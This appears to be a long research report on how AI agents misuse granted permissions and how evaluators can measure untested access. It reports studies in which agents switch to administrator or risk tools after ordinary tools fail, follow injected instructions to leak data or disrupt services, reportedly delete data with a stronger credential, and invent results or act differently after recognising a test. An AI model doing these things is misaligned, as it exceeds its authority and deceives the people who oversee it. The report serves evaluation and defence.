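The scoring also affects the FORTIS results for tools. Li and colleagues count a selection as over-privileged if it contains any tool outside their reference set, even one with low privileges. Empty and unreadable answers count as failures too, and they make up 22.8 points of GPT-5.4's 66.6% failure rate. Selections that leave out needed tools do not count as failures. The researchers conclude that failures run "always toward more privilege, never toward less", but their figures imply that Claude Opus 4.7 left out needed tools for about 26% of requests. FORTIS is good evidence that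 ambiguous requests and convenient tools lead to broader choices, but weaker evidence of how often agents exceed their authority.

In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues), the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes gave agents 12 ordinary office and personal tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival, handling a refund and booking a flight. The agents worked with email, calendars, databases and files that included material irrelevant to the task. None of the tasks involved an attacker. Each institute built its own test software and ran three unnamed models ten times on every task. Between 15% and 58% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the group of tasks and the software.

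An agent could do the work well and still mishandle data. In a task about a delayed delivery, a simulated customer pressed the agent for details of the company's suppliers. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models completed the task correctly every time but never met all the safety criteria, while the third model met them all.

One of the institutes' five risk categories, access-boundary awareness, covers agents that use tools, systems or records outside the legitimate limits of their task. The institutes had planned the tests around the sensitivity of the data, its audience and the organization's policies, and appear to have added this category after reviewing what the agents did. They do not score it separately, and the cases they describe in detail mostly involve sharing information with the wrong people. The tests therefore suggest that agents cross access boundaries during ordinary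 work, but do not measure how often.

### What changes after a tool fails

Most of the over-privileged choices in ToolPrivBench came after an error. In the original study, GPT-5.2 used a risk tool prematurely in 53 scenarios. It did so on its first call in 5 of them, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

Parkinson and colleagues tested the effect of failures by running the same scenarios with every tool working the first time. Qwen3-8B used a risk tool in 8.1% of these scenarios, compared with 56.6% premature use when standard tools failed at first. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 6.1% and 63.4%. Llama, the third model tested, showed no change. The comparison covered only the three small models that fitted on a laptop, but the larger models' low first-choice rates suggest that failures matter for them too.

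Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated failures "erode agents' confidence" in the standard tools. The records of tool calls also fit a simpler explanation, which is that agents tend not to repeat failed calls. The instructions allowed the agent to retry a failed tool or try another. An agent that always switches will have tried all three standard tools after three turns, leaving only risk tools. Much of Kimi's 87% could come from this habit rather than from anything to do with privilege. For an administrator, the result is the same either way, because the agent uses the stronger permission.

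In most scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried each standard tool once, received three errors, and then stopped and reported the problem, often adding that it had deliberately not used the stronger tools. Its rate of risk-tool use was low, but it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios. A company might still prefer an unfinished task to an unnecessary administrator override.

The agent in the PocketOS deletion also turned to a stronger credential after an error, according to the company's founder.

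### Instructions, labels and further training

General safety training did little to change which tools agents chose. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training to refuse harmful requests. On a separate test of harmful behaviour, Ministral-8B's score fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its premature use of risk tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Qwen2.5-7B also became much less harmful, yet its premature use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because a request to enrol a student is harmless, so training a model to refuse harmful requests would not make it refuse.

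Training aimed at privilege worked better. The researchers first trained models on 1,994 examples of agents keeping to standard tools, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and receives a score. The model gained 1 point for finishing with standard tools and lost 1 point for using a risk tool too early. Premature use of risk tools fell from 64.9% to 27.0% for Qwen3-8B, while its scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool use hardly changed. But in both the practice scenarios and the test, the standard tools failed once and then worked. The models may have learned to retry in that setting, and the result does not show how they would respond to a service that stays down for an hour.

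A developer who cannot retrain a model can still change its prompt and tool descriptions. Parkinson and colleagues compared five conditions. The first used the ordinary prompt. The second replaced it with an instruction to use the minimum necessary permissions and, after a failure, to retry or try tools at the same level. The third added a label to every tool's description, such as "Privilege: administer, cost 9/10". The fourth combined the instruction with the labels. The fifth was a control whose labels gave only a typical response time.

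A language model drafted the labels for all 3,264 tools without knowing which were risk tools. An independent rater agreed with 82% of the privilege classes in a sample of 150. The results for Qwen3.5-397B show the general pattern:

| Condition | Premature use | Any use of a risk tool | Completed without a risk tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
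| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Instruction and labels | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |
| Response-time labels | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |

Privilege labels reduced premature use on seven of the eight models, by 3 to 19 percentage points. The eighth, Claude, had almost none without them. Response-time labels produced no such reduction, so the effect came from the information about privilege and not just from the extra text. On four models, however, the privilege labels mainly delayed the use of a risk tool. In a scenario about publishing an article, Qwen3.5-397B with the ordinary prompt tried one standard tool and then switched to a risk tool. With privilege labels, it tried all three standard tools before using the same risk tool. When the instruction was added as well, it retried its first call, and the retry succeeded.

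The instruction tells the agent to retry, and retries always succeed in ToolPrivBench, so the instruction may help less with real services. The labels may also work less well in practice, because their costs separated standard tools from risk tools perfectly in every scenario. In a smaller test on two models, most of the labels' effect remained when the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers. Labels may therefore still help when some are slightly wrong, but an agent may also follow a wrong label.

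Five of the eight models completed fewer than a third of the scenarios without using a risk tool, even under the best condition for each model. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels can complement access controls but cannot replace them.

### Hostile instructions in what the agent reads

An attacker can put instructions in the emails, web pages and files that an agent reads, and the agent may follow them. This attack is called prompt injection. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested it with a system called GrantBox. They connected agents to ten real MCP servers in an isolated environment, with 122 tools for managing cloud services, databases, email and files. They generated 100 ordinary requests and 50 harmful instructions, such as to leak data or disrupt a service, and gave each harmful instruction a plausible reason.

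The team ran each of four models on 500 combinations of an ordinary request and a harmful instruction. The attacks succeeded 90.6% of the time on average when the agent chose each step after seeing the last result, and 79.1% of the time when it had to write a complete plan first. With planning, the rate for GPT-5 fell from 90.2% to 71.2%, but the rate for DeepSeek-v3 rose from 85.8% to 87.8%. The agents were more likely to ask for confirmation when an instruction would cause irreversible damage.

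These rates are for models with no added defences, facing attacks that the researchers had refined to be convincing. A company that filters incoming text or requires approval for some actions might see far fewer attacks succeed. The rates also include misuse of any permission, whether or not the user's request needed it. If an agent's job is to send email, an attacker can misuse that permission even when the agent has only the permissions it needs.

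Excess access lets an attack reach more. In their paper on elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which an instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. They point out that a token limited to reading the repository the task involved would have prevented this. The agent might still have followed the instruction, but GitHub would have refused its requests.

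### Whether constructed scenarios exaggerate the problem

The researchers designed all three benchmarks to make over-privilege possible and often tempting. Half the tools in every ToolPrivBench scenario are risk tools, and every standard tool fails on its first call. In FORTIS, the broader tools tend to need fewer details because Li and colleagues wanted them to be attractive. Real services fail less often, and a well-run company would not give an agent three ways to bypass the company's checks.

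An agent may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. Baek and colleagues saw this only in the flight-booking task. When the booking site would not open, one agent reasoned that it was in a "demo/test environment", invented the reservation details and started adding the flights to a calendar. An agent that believes its actions have no consequences might be more willing to use a powerful tool, so some of the measured rates could be too high. None of the studies measured the size of this effect.

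The objection is right about how often agents would misuse access in practice. The published rates apply when a stronger tool is available and, in most cases, an ordinary one has just failed. To estimate misuse, a company would also need to know how often those situations occur. Suppose the invoice agent handles 10,000 requests a year, and in 1% of them an ordinary tool fails while a stronger one is available. If it used a risk tool in 16% of those cases, as GPT-5.2 did in the rerun, it would use one about 16 times a year. That is a small share of its work, but one of those uses could delete a supplier.

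The objection is a weaker reason to dismiss the behaviour altogether. Temporary errors are common in real systems, and the ToolPrivBench agents received no hostile instructions. The premature-use measure also understates how often the agents used risk tools. The rates vary greatly between models, and many of the tested models already have successors, so a developer cannot assume that a new model will behave like any of them.

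In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). The totals alone do not show whether the agents acted by choice, after a failure or because they were manipulated. They are also not comparable with the ToolPrivBench rates, which come from scenarios that always offer a stronger tool.

### Permissions that no test offered the agent

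The benchmarks measured how agents used the tools researchers gave them, so they give no rate for permissions the agents had no chance to use. The rate for one permission is also a poor guide to the rate for another. In the original ToolPrivBench study, Llama-3.1-8B chose tools that bypassed safety checks in 74.1% of the relevant scenarios, but chose tools that affected more people or systems than necessary in only 28.3%.

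Baek and colleagues handled a similar problem by marking a safety criterion "not applicable" if the agent never reached the step at which it could have failed. For one model in Korea's runs, this applied to 19.1% of the criteria in one group of tasks. In another case, an agent had to summarize a list of software issues and remove sensitive data, but it read only the issues' titles. The language model that scored the run rated this safe. A human reviewer disagreed because the agent had never opened the text containing the sensitive data, so the run could not show whether the agent would have removed that data.

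The same reasoning applies to the invoice agent's untested permission to delete a supplier. A test that offered the deletion tool while every other tool worked would provide limited evidence, since Qwen3-8B seldom used risk tools until the standard ones failed. To learn how an agent will treat a permission, evaluators need to make it available and observe what the agent does when its usual tools stop working and when the material it reads contains hostile instructions.

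## Why evaluations leave permissions unexercised

Evaluators can give an agent tools, watch it use them and still leave many of its permissions unexercised. Suppose the developer of the invoice agent reports that it passed an evaluation with tools. For the permission to delete a supplier, that statement fits four different situations:

| What happened in the test | Example | What an evaluator learns |
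|---|---|---|
| The tool was absent or simulated | The agent had no deletion tool, or one that only returned "supplier deleted" | Without a tool, nothing about how the agent uses the permission. With a simulated one, whether the agent asks for a deletion, but not what the deletion does |
| The agent never called the tool | The agent finished every task without deleting anything | The agent left the tool alone in those tasks |
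| The agent called it only with harmless arguments | The agent deleted a made-up supplier with no invoices | The agent can make the call, but may not check for unpaid invoices first |
| The call failed or the service refused it | The test account was read-only, so the service rejected the deletion | The agent attempted a deletion, and its next step shows how it responds to an error |

All four could produce the same score if the evaluators record only whether the agent completed its tasks. To tell them apart, the evaluators need a list of the available tools and a log of every call, with its arguments and the service's response.

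### Restricted accounts and simulated services

Evaluators have good reason to give a test account narrower rights than the live one, since an agent with the live token could pay a real supplier by mistake. But if the test token permits 12 operations and the live token permits 40, no test task can exercise the other 28. If the agent never tries any of them, the log won't even contain a refusal.

Coding benchmarks can have the same limitation. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes large organizations whose code is spread over many repositories, with access boundaries that no single identity crosses. In Jarmak's view, whether results from a public single-repository benchmark carry over to such an organization should be tested rather than assumed. Evaluating an agent in one repository doesn't show what it would do with access to fifty.

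Simulated services let evaluators include dangerous operations safely, but they leave out much of what the real operations do. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests by government institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Commission. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, testers gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. All the tools were synthetic, meaning their code imitated an action without performing it. The testers accepted some loss of realism to avoid unexpected effects on the outside world.

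The loss of realism affected what the agents did. Agents often used search syntax that the real GitHub accepts but the simulated version did not support. Some of the original test sets had used a language model to simulate each tool, which is more flexible but gives different outputs between runs. The testers replaced these simulations with handwritten tools to compare languages consistently.

A simulated tool also lacks any side effect that its programmer did not think to include. In the PocketOS incident, deleting a storage volume also made its backups unavailable, at least in Railway's interface. A simulated deletion that only returned a success message would not have revealed this to the evaluators or the agent.

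Evaluators can also make the opposite error and underestimate how much outside access a test environment has. The list of tools is a poor guide to that access. In another part of the joint exercise, testers removed either the agents' Python tool or their command-line tools, but left the underlying programs installed. Success rates fell only slightly, because the agents usually reached the same programs through the tools they still had. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a coding agent found the official fix for its task in the project's version history and copied it.

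### Tasks the agent can solve another way

An agent with a working tool may have no reason to call it. *CodeCompass* (2026) tested a coding agent with a graph tool for navigating code, and the agent ignored the tool in 51 trials, or 58% of the total. It used the tool in none of the 30 trials on structural tasks, although the tool was designed mainly for structural dependencies. Ordinary file searching and reading already scored about 80% on those tasks, so the paper suggests that skipping the extra step was reasonable.

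*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) found a similar pattern with MCP tools. It compared seven scaffolds on one software task, which agents could also complete with ordinary command-line tools. Only 6 of 21 runs used the attached MCP tools exclusively. Removing the command-line tools solved the problem, but telling the agents to use the MCP tools did not.

Instructions worked better in one part of the *CodeCompass* study, where an agent with a checklist at the end of its prompt used the graph tool in all 31 trials on a group of tasks that needed it. The improved prompt did not solve the problem on the structural tasks. Both studies cover a narrow range of work, so their rates may not apply elsewhere, but they show that an evaluator cannot assume an agent used a tool because it was available, or even because the agent was told to use it.

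When an agent takes another route, it may exercise different permissions from the ones the evaluator meant to test. If the invoice agent looks up a supplier through a shell instead of its supplier tool, it may use another credential. The evaluator would then get a correct answer without having tested the supplier tool, along with a record of unplanned access.

Evaluators can find out which tasks need a tool by running the same tasks without it. Jarmak includes removing a component and rerunning the evaluation among the basic comparisons for coding agents. Evaluators who want to measure how well the agent uses the tool can then drop the tasks the agent solved without it, because those tasks don't require the tool.

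Evaluators studying over-privilege should keep tasks that the invoice agent can complete without deleting anything, because these are a fair test of whether it leaves the deletion tool alone. Such tasks provide no evidence of how carefully the agent would delete a supplier. Evaluators need different tasks for that, in which deletion is the right action and the agent has to choose the right supplier.

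### Errors that never occur

Most over-privileged choices in ToolPrivBench followed an error, so an evaluation in which every service works will miss many of the cases where an agent would use its extra permissions.

Even a test with many errors may include few that involve permissions. In the cybersecurity part of the joint exercise, where testers removed tools, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open-weight models on sets of hacking puzzles. One set, Intercode, has 79 puzzles, and each model attempted every puzzle ten times. A language model then scanned the transcripts for problems with the tasks. Seah and colleagues report that about half of the runs included a missing, damaged or wrongly formatted file, while permission problems were "virtually absent".

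The scan can make mistakes, but if it is roughly right, these agents often encountered missing files but almost never had a request refused. Their runs are therefore of little use for predicting whether an agent would look for a stronger credential after a service refused its request, as the PocketOS agent reportedly did.

Evaluators can create such errors deliberately. Jarmak covers fault injection, in which testers interrupt a system at chosen points to check whether it recovers. For the invoice agent, evaluators could revoke its permission to read purchase orders halfway through a task and record whether it stops, asks the clerk for help or tries another account.

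### Calls with harmless arguments

A single successful call tests only a small part of what a permission allows. If the invoice agent pays £20 to a test supplier, it has used its permission to make payments, but the same permission might allow it to pay £200,000 to a supplier whose bank details changed that morning. A log that lists only tool names would record both calls as "make payment".

Test data tends to be harmless because evaluators write it to be clear. An evaluator testing whether the agent can pay an invoice will probably supply one valid invoice and one matching supplier. If two suppliers had the same name, the agent would have to notice the ambiguity before using its permission to pay.

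In some tasks of this type in the joint exercise, the user asked the agent to send information to a person, but several people had that name or the user gave no address. In another, the user asked it to post some tweets from a file, one of which contained sensitive information such as a password. The agent could pass by asking the user to clarify or by leaving out the sensitive text. A task with one recipient and no secrets would have exercised the same tools without giving the agent a chance to choose the wrong recipient or post sensitive information.

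Hostile content in a test can also be harmless. The testers hid malicious instructions in simulated websites and social media profiles, but agents sometimes copied them as ordinary text instead of treating them as instructions. Seah and colleagues conclude that the injected text needs to be more realistic. An agent that passed this way had read the hostile material, but its pass is only weak evidence that it would resist a more convincing attack.

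### Calls that fail

Tool calls can fail because of the agent, the simulated tool or the test environment. In the Intercode runs, a keyword search found signs of environment faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. One puzzle's instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. A more capable model might have worked around most of these faults, so they do not prove the puzzles were impossible.

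A failed call can also distort a safety score. For ordinary tasks that an agent could handle unsafely, the joint exercise counted both harmful actions and the inability to operate a tool as failures. Testers could mark a result "NA" when a technical failure made it impossible to judge, but the pass rate still included those tasks in its denominator. A low pass rate could therefore come from dangerous behaviour, broken tools or both. The original labels could not show how often tool use succeeded, so France's institute wrote an alternative scoring prompt to check whether tool calls had failed.

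Counting tool calls does not reliably show which permissions an evaluation exercised, because the count can include calls that never reached any service. Model F called a nonexistent tool at least once in 33% of its attempts.

Mohl and colleagues developed a more systematic check. They wrote a rubric for judging from a transcript whether the tools a benchmark requires were accessible:

| Score | Evidence in the transcript |
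|---|---|
| 0 | All required tools worked reliably |
| 1 | There were minor or ambiguous access problems, which may not have affected the result |
| 2 | There were clear failures, but the agent could work around them |
| 3 | Required tools were often or always unavailable, and the agent failed as a result |

The rubric helps evaluators find tests that measured a broken environment instead of the agent's ability. It is less useful for finding unexercised permissions, because it excludes failed calls to tools the task did not require. If the invoice agent tried to delete a supplier while checking an invoice and the deletion tool was broken, the transcript could still score 0. A tool the agent never called would leave no failure in the transcript.

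Automated scoring was also unreliable for this problem. Mohl and colleagues had two language models look for four types of flaw, and the models did worst on tool failure. The models scanned 895 transcripts for it, and people checked 167 of these and confirmed 10 clear failures. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that GPT-5.4 found 74% of the failures, but only 16% of the transcripts it flagged had one. They estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 17% of the failures. With so few confirmed cases, these estimates are very uncertain. The researchers suggest the task is hard because failed commands are common and a scanner often can't tell which ones the benchmark intended. In one benchmark, for example, installing missing software is part of the test.

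*International joint testing exercise*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the joint tests, advises evaluators to check that every task could be completed and to consider excluding tasks that repeatedly hit environment faults. These steps make the score a better measure of ability. But if only the excluded tasks would have used a certain permission, the evaluation leaves that permission unexercised, so the evaluators should repair those tasks and rerun them.

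### Ability that the test does not draw out

An agent may fail to use a permission because the evaluators gave it too few attempts, too little computing time or a poor prompt. This is called under-elicitation, and it can make an agent appear unable to do something it could do under other conditions.

Part of the problem is that a single run can miss what a model is able to do. Model F succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others on 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles, as did Model E on 39. Running each puzzle once would have recorded many failures on puzzles that the model could solve. The fraud and leakage results were reported for only one run per model and language.

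Letting a model process more text does not always help. The testers doubled the limit for each attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of text, not credentials), which produced almost no additional successes. They recommend setting the limit beyond the point where more text stops helping, and warn that this point may be higher for more capable models.

Low ability can also look like safe behaviour. On tasks involving sensitive information, one model did about 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute, which assessed the Farsi runs, suspected that the model was worse at following the attackers' instructions in Farsi, not more cautious. The institute saw many more failed tool calls in Farsi, and it expects models to become less safe in that language as their ability improves. Similarly, if the invoice agent fails to delete a supplier because it fills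 in the request incorrectly, a new model with the same token may succeed.

Recognizing a test can also change what an agent does, as in Baek and colleagues' flight-booking task. In the joint exercise's English runs, Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in which an agent appeared to know that its environment was simulated. One agent created a false identity and applied for a social security number, while warning that people should use such simulations responsibly. It might have refused if it had believed the application was real. Other agents might avoid a powerful tool because they suspect that someone is watching. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often either happens, and the testers attribute many of them to the design of the tools.

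### How developers test agents before release

The examples so far come mostly from researchers and government institutes. For developers' own practice, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Of the survey responses, 86 concerned agents in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so some of the results rest on far fewer answers:

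| Finding | Sample |
|---|---|
| 74% used people to check the agent's output | 31 survey respondents |
| 52% used a language model as a judge | The same 31 |
| 42% used rule-based checks | The same 31 |
| 75% had no benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with expected outputs | 20 interviewed teams |
| 68% of agents took at most 10 steps before a person intervened | 60 survey respondents |

The 74% figure therefore represents about 23 people. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and the survey respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' professional networks. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They did not measure how many of an agent's permissions its developers had tested.

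The methods still suggest why evaluations would miss many permissions. A person who checks an agent's answer can find a wrong total on an invoice, but the answer doesn't show the 31 operations that the agent could have performed and didn't. The 15 teams without a benchmark relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system. These methods depend largely on what happens in use, so an agent may exercise a permission for the first time on a live service.

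Teams that did build test sets often started with a core of questions and approved answers, then added cases from users' interactions. The added cases should gradually exercise more of the permissions the job needs, but they are unlikely to exercise the ones it doesn't need, because users seldom make requests that require them.

Many of the interviewed teams limited the possible damage by restricting the agent. One gave its agent read-only access, so it could write bug reports for engineers but not change the live system. Another gave its agent the same permissions as the user. Pan and colleagues describe both as ways to control risk. Read-only access removes every untested permission to make changes, but an agent with a user's permissions can do everything that user can, whether or not a test has covered it.

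## Measuring how much of an agent's access was tested

An evaluator can find the permissions that an evaluation missed by comparing the operations the agent's credentials permit with those the agent carried out in the tests. The invoice agent's token permits 40 operations and its tests used 9, so 31 were untested. Software engineers similarly calculate what share of a program's code their tests ran.

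### Listing the access and logging its use

The list of permitted operations has to come from the outside system, because the agent's tool manifest (the declared list of its tools) contains only the 12 operations that the developer chose to offer. The accounting service's administrator can look up the account behind the token, its scopes and the operations each scope allows. The evaluator then adds the operations allowed by any other credential the agent can read and use, and dates the list because access can change.

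During the tests, the harness should record every tool call. *VeriGrey* (2026), which tests agents against prompt injection, does this with a small addition to the harness that records each call's tool name and arguments in order. If the agent has a shell, the harness log can miss operations, because it records the command that runs a script but not the requests the script sends. The accounting service's log will contain those requests, and evaluators can tell them apart from other traffic if no other program uses the test agent's account.

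The evaluator next maps calls to operations, which rarely match one to one. One call to a "pay invoice" tool might involve three operations, since it reads the invoice, looks up the supplier and creates the payment. An "update supplier" tool might change either a phone number or a bank account, and the service may treat those as separate operations. An operation belongs in E, the set of exercised permissions, only if the real service or a faithful copy carried it out. Refused and simulated calls provide weaker evidence, so the evaluator should list them separately.

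Evaluators also need evidence about operations that the agent is not supposed to have. In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) count a restriction as tested only if the log contains an attempt, a refusal or some other explicit sign of the restriction. The absence of a call to the forbidden tool is not enough. They wrote requests that tempted agents to use tools outside their role, in ten workflows with 248 such restrictions, and the agents attempted the forbidden call in 23 cases. This was a single run with one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and mock tools. An evaluator could check the list of 40 operations in a similar way, by sending the accounting service requests that it ought to refuse. Any request that the service carries out shows that the list is missing an operation.

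### Permission coverage and its denominator

Permission coverage is the number of exercised permissions divided by the number of granted ones:

permission coverage = |E| / |G|

E includes only operations that the live credentials also permit, so a test account with extra rights cannot raise the score. The same test of the invoice agent gives very different percentages with other denominators:

| Denominator | Calculation | Coverage |
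|---|---|---|
| Operations the job needs | 7 of 8 | 87.5% |
| Tools offered to the agent | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| Operations the token permits | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| The same, plus 200 operations on a cloud key the agent can read and use | 9 of 240 | 3.75% |

*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, calculates tool coverage by dividing the number of tools the tests trigger by the number offered to the agent. In its example, an agent with 10 tools whose tests trigger 3 of them has a tool coverage of 0.30. This measure suits a developer who wants to know whether a tool still works after an update, but it leaves out any operation that the token permits and no tool offers. For the invoice agent, that excludes 28 of the 40 operations.

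Coverage falls in the last row of the table because the agent's access has grown while the tests have stayed the same. Coverage can also rise without new tests if an administrator removes permissions. A coverage percentage means little without its denominator, since a company could truthfully report either 87.5% or 3.75% for the same tests.

The score also weights all operations equally, so reading an invoice counts as much as deleting a supplier. Suppose 10 of the 40 operations are hard to reverse and the tests used one of them. Coverage of those operations is then 10%, but the overall score of 22.5% does not show this. The evaluator should list the 31 untested operations with the score so that readers can judge which ones matter.

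### Arguments, resources and roles

A single trivial call raises tool coverage as much as a varied set of calls, as *AgentAssay* acknowledges.

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) measured a related gap in the harness, the software around the model. It examined conditions in the harness's code that depend on the model's output, such as a check on whether a payment exceeds a limit. Existing tests reached 101 (61%) of the 165 conditions that handle tool actions, but tried every outcome of only 63 (38%). The tests left at least one outcome untried in the other 38 conditions they reached, as would happen if they included a payment below the limit but none above it.

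A finer unit of coverage combines the operation with the resource it affects. If the invoice agent's token permits 40 operations on the accounts of each of four subsidiaries, there are 160 combinations of operation and subsidiary. An evaluation that used 9 operations in one subsidiary covered 5.6% of them.

With delegated access, an agent's permissions differ from user to user. Tests that used only clerks' accounts would miss every operation reserved for managers, so the evaluator needs a separate coverage figure for each role.

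### Pairs of operations

Some harm requires two operations in the same task. A set of n operations contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the token's 40 operations form 780 pairs and the 9 tested operations form 36. The evaluation therefore covered at most 4.6% of the pairs, and it covered that many only if each of the 36 pairs occurred in at least one run. For groups of three operations, the maximum is 84 out of 9,880, or less than 1%.

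Order can also matter, since changing a supplier's bank account and then paying the supplier is riskier than paying first. Counting each order separately doubles both numbers, to 72 out of 1,560, so the percentage stays the same. An evaluator can count either way if the log keeps calls in sequence, as in *VeriGrey*.

### Choosing which combinations to run

Nobody can test every combination of operations, amounts, suppliers and users. Combinatorial testing is a way to choose a small set of tests that still includes every combination of a few values at a time. Suppose evaluators want to test payments while varying four conditions with three values each. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, but nine tests can include every pair of values:

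| Test | Amount | Supplier | Source of the instruction | Accounting service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20 | Long-standing | Clerk | Works |
| 2 | £20 | New | Manager | Refuses the payment |
| 3 | £20 | Bank details changed today | Text in an invoice | Fails once |
| 4 | £5,000 | Long-standing | Manager | Fails once |
| 5 | £5,000 | New | Text in an invoice | Works |
| 6 | £5,000 | Bank details changed today | Clerk | Refuses the payment |
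| 7 | £200,000 | Long-standing | Text in an invoice | Refuses the payment |
| 8 | £200,000 | New | Clerk | Fails once |
| 9 | £200,000 | Bank details changed today | Manager | Works |

Covering all 54 pairs of values takes at least nine tests, because each test contains six pairs. The method works well if most failures depend on one or two conditions, but it can miss failures that depend on three. For example, the nine tests omit a £200,000 payment, requested by text in an invoice, to a supplier whose bank details changed today. This may be the most dangerous case. Evaluators can add such cases by hand, or use 27 tests to include every combination of three values.

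The same approach applies to pairs of operations. A run in which the agent uses five operations covers 10 pairs, so covering all 780 would take at least 78 such runs. In practice it would take more, because evaluators write the tasks but the agent chooses the operations. Kahani and Bagherzadeh tried to write requests that would lead agents to use each of their permitted tools. With up to five attempts per tool, they succeeded about 70% of the time (their paper gives both 54 of 75 and 45 of 65).

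Evaluators can also prioritize pairs of operations in which one makes the other possible. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mapped such dependencies among 914 simulated tools from 30 services. A language model listed what each tool requires and changes. The map links one tool to another if the first could supply something the second requires. For example, creating a document makes it possible to share it. The map contains 29,367 links, about 3.5% of all ordered pairs of tools. To build a test, the system starts from a tool that could cause harm and follows the links backwards.

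If the same share applied to the invoice agent's token, about 55 of its 1,560 ordered pairs would get priority. The real number would probably be higher, since operations within one accounting service are more closely related than tools from 30 different services. The model that maps the links can also miss some, so evaluators shouldn't treat the remaining pairs as safe.

### How many runs are enough

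An agent may handle the same task differently each time, so one success is little evidence of how often it would fail. If the agent fails in a proportion p of runs, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence. For 300 runs without a failure, the bound is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

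An agent that fails on more than 1% of runs has less than a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. For other large numbers of runs, the corresponding failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of runs.

| Runs, all without failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One failure in 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Even the 1% bound is compatible with 100 failures in 10,000 payments.

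The bound applies only to the conditions tested. If all 300 runs were £20 payments to long-standing suppliers, they put no bound on failures with £200,000 payments to new ones. The runs must also be independent. If evaluators don't reset the test database, for example, one early mistake may affect many later runs.

Testing gives no bound for an operation with no runs. Clean results for 9 operations are not evidence about the other 31 unless the agent treats them all alike. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, did not do this with the stronger tools in ToolPrivBench.

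Testing each of the 40 operations to this standard, with 300 runs under one set of conditions, would take 12,000 runs. Doing the same for each of the 780 pairs would take 234,000. Evaluators will therefore have to save the 300-run tests for operations where a failure would do the most damage.

### Two published coverage scores

Jung and colleagues, a team at Meta, measured tool coverage as the share of the 914 tools that an agent used at least once. They gave four models harmless requests in situations where carrying them out carelessly could cause harm. They compared their method with two earlier ones, STAC and TRACE, using 250 scenarios per model for each method. The averages across the models were:

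| Method | Tool coverage | Share of use from the ten most used tools | Scenarios with confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-AgentRed | 41.5% | 24.3% | 19.2% |
| STAC | 13.9% | 43.2% | 10.5% |
| TRACE | 23.7% | 48.9% | 2.7% |

The third column measures how concentrated the runs are in a few tools. Two evaluations can have the same coverage even if one spreads its runs evenly and the other uses most tools only once. A high share for the ten most-used tools indicates the second case.

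X-AgentRed had the widest coverage and found the most harm, but TRACE found much less harm than STAC despite covering more tools. Coverage is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a set of tests finds problems. Even X-AgentRed left more than half the tools unused on every model.

The exact figures are uncertain. The researchers ran each configuration once, and a language model simulated all the services. DeepSeek-V4-Pro could accept only 256 tools at a time, so most of the 914 were missing from each of its scenarios. The harm rates depend heavily on the judges, two language models that both had to agree before a scenario counted as harmful. If one had been enough, X-AgentRed's rates would have been 15 to 30 percentage points higher, depending on the model.

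A coverage score can also reach its maximum and stop being useful. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an Amazon Web Services agent that investigates security alerts, using 794 cases based on real incidents. For each type of attack, the researchers listed the tools a proper investigation should use. The agent used all of them every time, scoring 100%. The researchers called this a "ceiling effect" and made the measure optional.

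The same agent reportedly dismissed only 73.4% of false alarms and found 41.9% of the facts that required active investigation. The paper's breakdown by type of attack implies lower figures, about 69% and 34%. Either way, the agent used every expected tool and still missed most of what it could have found with them. The tool-use score also can't distinguish a good agent from a mediocre one if both reach 100%. And because the 100% is a share of the expected tools, it doesn't show how much of the agent's access to the cloud accounts went untested.

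### Why safe permissions can be unsafe together

Suppose the invoice agent can change a supplier's bank details and make payments. Changing the details moves no money, and a payment to the correct account reaches the supplier. But an agent that does both can send the company's money to a thief. Separate tests of the two operations could both pass without revealing this risk.

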